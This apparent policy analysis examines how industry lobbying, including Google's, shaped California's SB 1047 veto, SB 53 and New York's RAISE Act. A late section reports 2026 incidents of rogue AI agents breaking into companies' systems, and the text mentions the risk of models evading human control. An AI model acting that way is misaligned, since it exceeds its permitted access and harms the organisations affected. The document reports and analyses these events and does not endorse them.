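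| Adopt a framework like SB 53 | RAISE Act | Most of the text matches, but New York added a faster deadline, registration and a new office | Partly met |

The associations got seven of the fourteen requests in full and two in part. This count is crude because the requests aren't equally important. Avoiding new liability is worth far more to a company like Google than having 60 days to correct its paperwork.

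Most of the successful requests removed duties that could have delayed a release, cost a developer a lot of money or given the state early notice of problems. The associations had spent 2024 arguing that states shouldn't regulate the development of large models at all, but California and New York now both do.

The Chamber of Progress also objected that the risk of a model evading human control was too abstract to plan for, as quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote. SB 53 still covers that risk and requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

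The first claim is true if the laws are compared with the earlier bills. Compared with early 2024, when neither state had a law of this kind, both laws were a step away from what the industry wanted. The industry also changed its position. Tech:NYC wanted a veto in June 2025, but by December it asked only for a law closer to California's, which was much easier to grant.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

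Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave three main objections. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. It would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. And it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

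Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing, the opposite of what the associations had argued.

Some of Newsom's veto message resembles the Chamber's letter of three weeks earlier. The Chamber argued that a size threshold would miss cheaper but dangerous models, pointed to the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, and suggested an executive order or a new bill the following year. Newsom made the first two points and signed a new bill a year later. But much of the letter was about liability, checks on cloud customers and shutdown requirements, none of which Newsom listed among his objections. The Chamber also counted 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, while Newsom counted 32, so he probably didn't take his figure from the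 letter.

Newsom had also expressed doubts before the bill reached him. The Markup reported that at an AI symposium in May 2024 he warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object", though he also said the state had an obligation to lead. The Chamber quoted the warning to him in September. His earlier doubts are decent evidence that the September letters didn't change his mind, but the associations had been lobbying the legislature since March and may have reached him too.

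Newsom was also under pressure from his own party. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that SB 1047 still had "substantial problems" after Wiener's amendments. They had written to Newsom four days earlier. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Companies and associations used this opposition in their lobbying. The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) mentioned Pelosi and California's congressional delegation in its first paragraph. Newsom may have cared more about the views of senior Democrats than about any company's letter, but some of those Democrats may have heard from the companies first.

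Newsom signed SB 53 even though two of his three objections to SB 1047 also apply to it. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue test that further narrows its main duties, and takes no account of how people use a model. It differs from SB 1047 in how much it requires. It has no release ban or shutdown requirement, and it creates no new liability.

Critics can fairly say that this was what the industry had cared about all along. Newsom's defenders can answer that a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light, because publishing a document about a harmless model wastes some staff time, while wrongly banning the model would do real damage. Newsom's veto message objected to "stringent standards", which fits the defenders' reading reasonably well.

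### The working group and SB 53's late changes

Newsom addressed his third objection, the lack of evidence, by convening the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The day after the veto, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he planned to work with Fei-Fei Li. She led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a Berkeley dean, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had opposed SB 1047, so the choice of experts wasn't neutral, but the group did not simply recommend what industry had requested.

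The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It didn't endorse any bill, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, but promoted an approach it called "trust, but verify". In a letter quoted in the floor analysis, SB 53's supporters matched the bill to four of the group's recommendations:

- developers should disclose how they manage risks;
- they should disclose what they find when they assess models before release;
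- the state should collect incident reports from developers, and from users who choose to send them;
- the law should protect whistleblowers who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

The working group's report helps explain SB 53's basic design, which relied on disclosure and had no release ban. That design can be explained without assuming a secret deal with lobbyists.

The group's work is a poor explanation for the changes made in August and September. The group had finished by then, and several of the changes went against its advice. Legislators narrowed protection for whistleblowers, which the group had wanted to widen, and removed the audits, although the group had emphasised independent evaluation. The group also wanted incident reports to build up evidence, but the final text exempted thefts of model weights that hadn't yet hurt anyone. The changes on whistleblowers and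 incidents went in the direction the Chamber's coalition had asked for in July.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 became weaker after tech industry lobbying. That order of events is well supported. San Francisco Public Press cited a Rolling Stone report that industry representatives descended on the Capitol in the final weeks, and Wiener's office had acknowledged talking with TechNet.

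Cost is another possible cause, though it doesn't explain much here. The floor analysis estimated that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff, and the bill went through the appropriations committee, whose job is to find savings. But removing contractors from the whistleblower clauses saves the state very little, and developers would presumably have paid for their own audits. It is also plausible that Wiener made concessions to secure Newsom's signature after Newsom vetoed his previous bill, but no public document shows what Newsom's office asked for.

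Lobbying is the best available explanation for the late changes, though an incomplete one, and the records that could confirm it are closed. Wiener didn't respond when the Public Press requested his correspondence with industry, and legislative officials refused to release it, citing an exemption in the state's Legislative Open Records Act. That exemption would also cover innocent correspondence, so the refusal isn't evidence of a deal, but without the records nobody outside can check who asked for which change.

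### Why Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

Hochul sent legislators her replacement text on 9 December 2025, according to Dayen in The American Prospect. That left ten days to negotiate. By then she had at least five possible reasons to weaken the bill.

Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, which explains why she started from SB 53's text instead of merely softening the legislature's. But this doesn't rule out industry influence, because tech lobbyists were also arguing that state laws should be uniform. Axios reported that they used this argument to negotiate changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. If that argument persuaded Hochul, the lobbying worked and she also acted on the merits.

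**The federal threat.** Copying SB 53 gave Hochul little protection from President Trump's order against state AI laws, since SB 53 was itself a state AI law. Trump signed the order on 11 December, two days after she sent her rewrite, but he had announced it beforehand, so she could have been preparing for it. Yet she presented her signing of the RAISE Act as defiance of Washington. In a post quoted in City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she wrote that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from AI's harms and that she did.

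The super PAC Leading the Future had more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its affiliates released its first attack ad against Bores in the same week as Hochul's rewrite. Lapowsky pointed out that the congressional primary was still many months away, which suggested that the ad was partly meant for the governor. According to Fox News, Bores told Rolling Stone that the campaign was "a message to the governor" and that its backers wanted Hochul to fear being next. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

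Hochul was running for re-election in 2026, so the threat was credible. But the gut reaction was a guess by someone who disliked the rewrite. The ad probably appeared too late to change much, though the group's plans to defeat Bores had been public since November. Hochul also signed a law that went beyond SB 53 in several ways, which she might have avoided if she had been badly frightened.

Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) describes the American Innovators Network as a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. The group sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act in June. Transformer found that it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, one of them for "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The group also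 spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of the Facebook ads gave people a form letter to send to Hochul. Almost $60,000 went on Google ads, which appeared more than 6 million times, but Google sells ads to all sorts of campaigns, so this doesn't show Google's own position.

Gounardes made fun of the campaign, saying it told New Yorkers that the bill would destroy "rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". But he also admitted that it had an effect, telling the Public Press that during the December negotiations "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community". This is some of the best evidence for the second claim, because Gounardes was in the negotiations and had to defend the result. However, it is about pressure on the sponsors and doesn't show what moved Hochul.

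Both sides raised money for Hochul while her decision on the bill was pending. Bores's October event brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, according to a New York Times story cited by the Public Press. Dayen's sources suggested that she had let the bill sit for months to get as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson denied that donations mattered and told Lapowsky that Hochul judged every bill on its merits.

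The accounts of the industry's fundraising don't include a total to compare with Bores's $250,000, so it is unclear which side gave more. Donations probably got both sides some of Governor Hochul's attention, but they don't explain why she chose one side's text.

Public opinion can't explain Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act either, because she was moving away from what most voters supported. Transformer reported that polls found 84% of New Yorkers in favor of the bill, though few of them were likely to follow the issue closely.

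The San Francisco Public Press gives the most forceful account of industry pressure. It calls the matching laws "a demonstration of the power of wealthy industries" to get the wording they prefer. It found that the provisions New York took from SB 53 match the Californian text by about 95%, and that copying only 12 lines was enough to stop early reports of dangers. Newsom said in January 2026 that New York had "adopted our approach". The matching text shows that New York copied California, but not why Hochul wanted to. Her opening offer went further than Tech:NYC had asked, which is evidence against the view that she simply did what lobbyists told her.

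The final law also differed from Hochul's opening offer, which one of Lapowsky's sources had summed up as "take it or leave it". City & State reported an initial stalemate, but legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline and a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has happened. They also changed Hochul's draft so that a developer must explain how it will "handle" a risk, rather than "approach" it, and must describe its measures in detail. Bores said this proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

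Lobbying very probably contributed to the rewrite. The industry wanted this outcome, had access to the governor and was spending heavily at the right time, and a sponsor of the bill has described the pressure. How much it contributed is less clear, because even a governor with no campaign to finance might have preferred to copy SB 53 once California had passed it.

### The governors change course in 2026

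Both governors later reconsidered ideas they had rejected. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of SB 1047. The order asked experts to consider independent audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models, but didn't require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). By November, Newsom was promoting the kill switch among his own policy recommendations (LAist, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

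Hochul raised the same idea three days after Newsom's order. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this "a significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the RAISE Act less than a year earlier.

These reversals give some support to the governors' account, especially Newsom's. He said in 2024 that he wanted evidence before imposing strict rules, and he changed his position once there was some. But the reversals also fit the view that politicians respond to pressure. By the autumn of 2026, voters were hearing about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and siding with developers had become politically riskier. Even OpenAI was asking for a tougher SB 53, so a governor who wanted stricter rules no longer faced a united industry.

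### Google's share

Google's role is easiest to see in the defeat of SB 1047, which it opposed in its own name and Newsom vetoed. But OpenAI, Meta and many associations also opposed the bill, with similar warnings. Meta, for example, wrote that it would "deter AI innovation in California". Newsom's worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public could have come from any of the three companies' letters, or from none of them. Because the bill had so many other opponents, he would probably have vetoed it without Google's letter.

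No change to any of the three bills can be traced to Google alone. SB 53's omission of the checks on cloud customers seems more likely than some other changes to reflect Google's lobbying, since Google has a large cloud business. But Amazon and Microsoft had the same interest, and Anthropic, which had no cloud business to protect, had asked for the same deletion.

Other groups were much more visible than Google on the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator as the firms behind the campaign for a veto. The bill's sponsors also blamed venture capitalists. Bloomberg Government reported that Alphabet concentrated its New York spending on bills of this kind, but Anthropic also registered to lobby in the state for the first time in July 2025, a month after the bill passed.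 Several frontier developers therefore had the chance to ask for changes in the months after passage.

The associations' letters don't show Google's own influence either. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Apple and Amazon alongside Google as members of the Chamber of Progress. When the group asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, it wanted what Andreessen Horowitz openly wanted, and Google may have had little to do with the request.

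Google's silence on SB 53 is hard to interpret. In 2026 it publicly opposed another of Wiener's bills, SB 1074, which would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products; the California Senate Rules Committee names Google as an opponent. Google's willingness to oppose Wiener openly when a bill threatened its main business makes it a little more likely that the company found SB 53 acceptable. But Google fought the 2025 browser bill, which also threatened its main business, through other groups without taking a public position.

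Google may well have helped weaken all three bills, but the public evidence shows only that it opposed one and probably lobbied on the others. In California, correspondence with Wiener's office could settle the matter if the legislature released it. In New York, the best source is the RAISE Act's bill jacket, which may contain letters to Hochul's counsel. A letter from Google asking for the act to use SB 53's wording would be the first direct evidence that it sought the rewrite. If the jacket holds no such letter, Google could still have made the request in a meeting or by phone.
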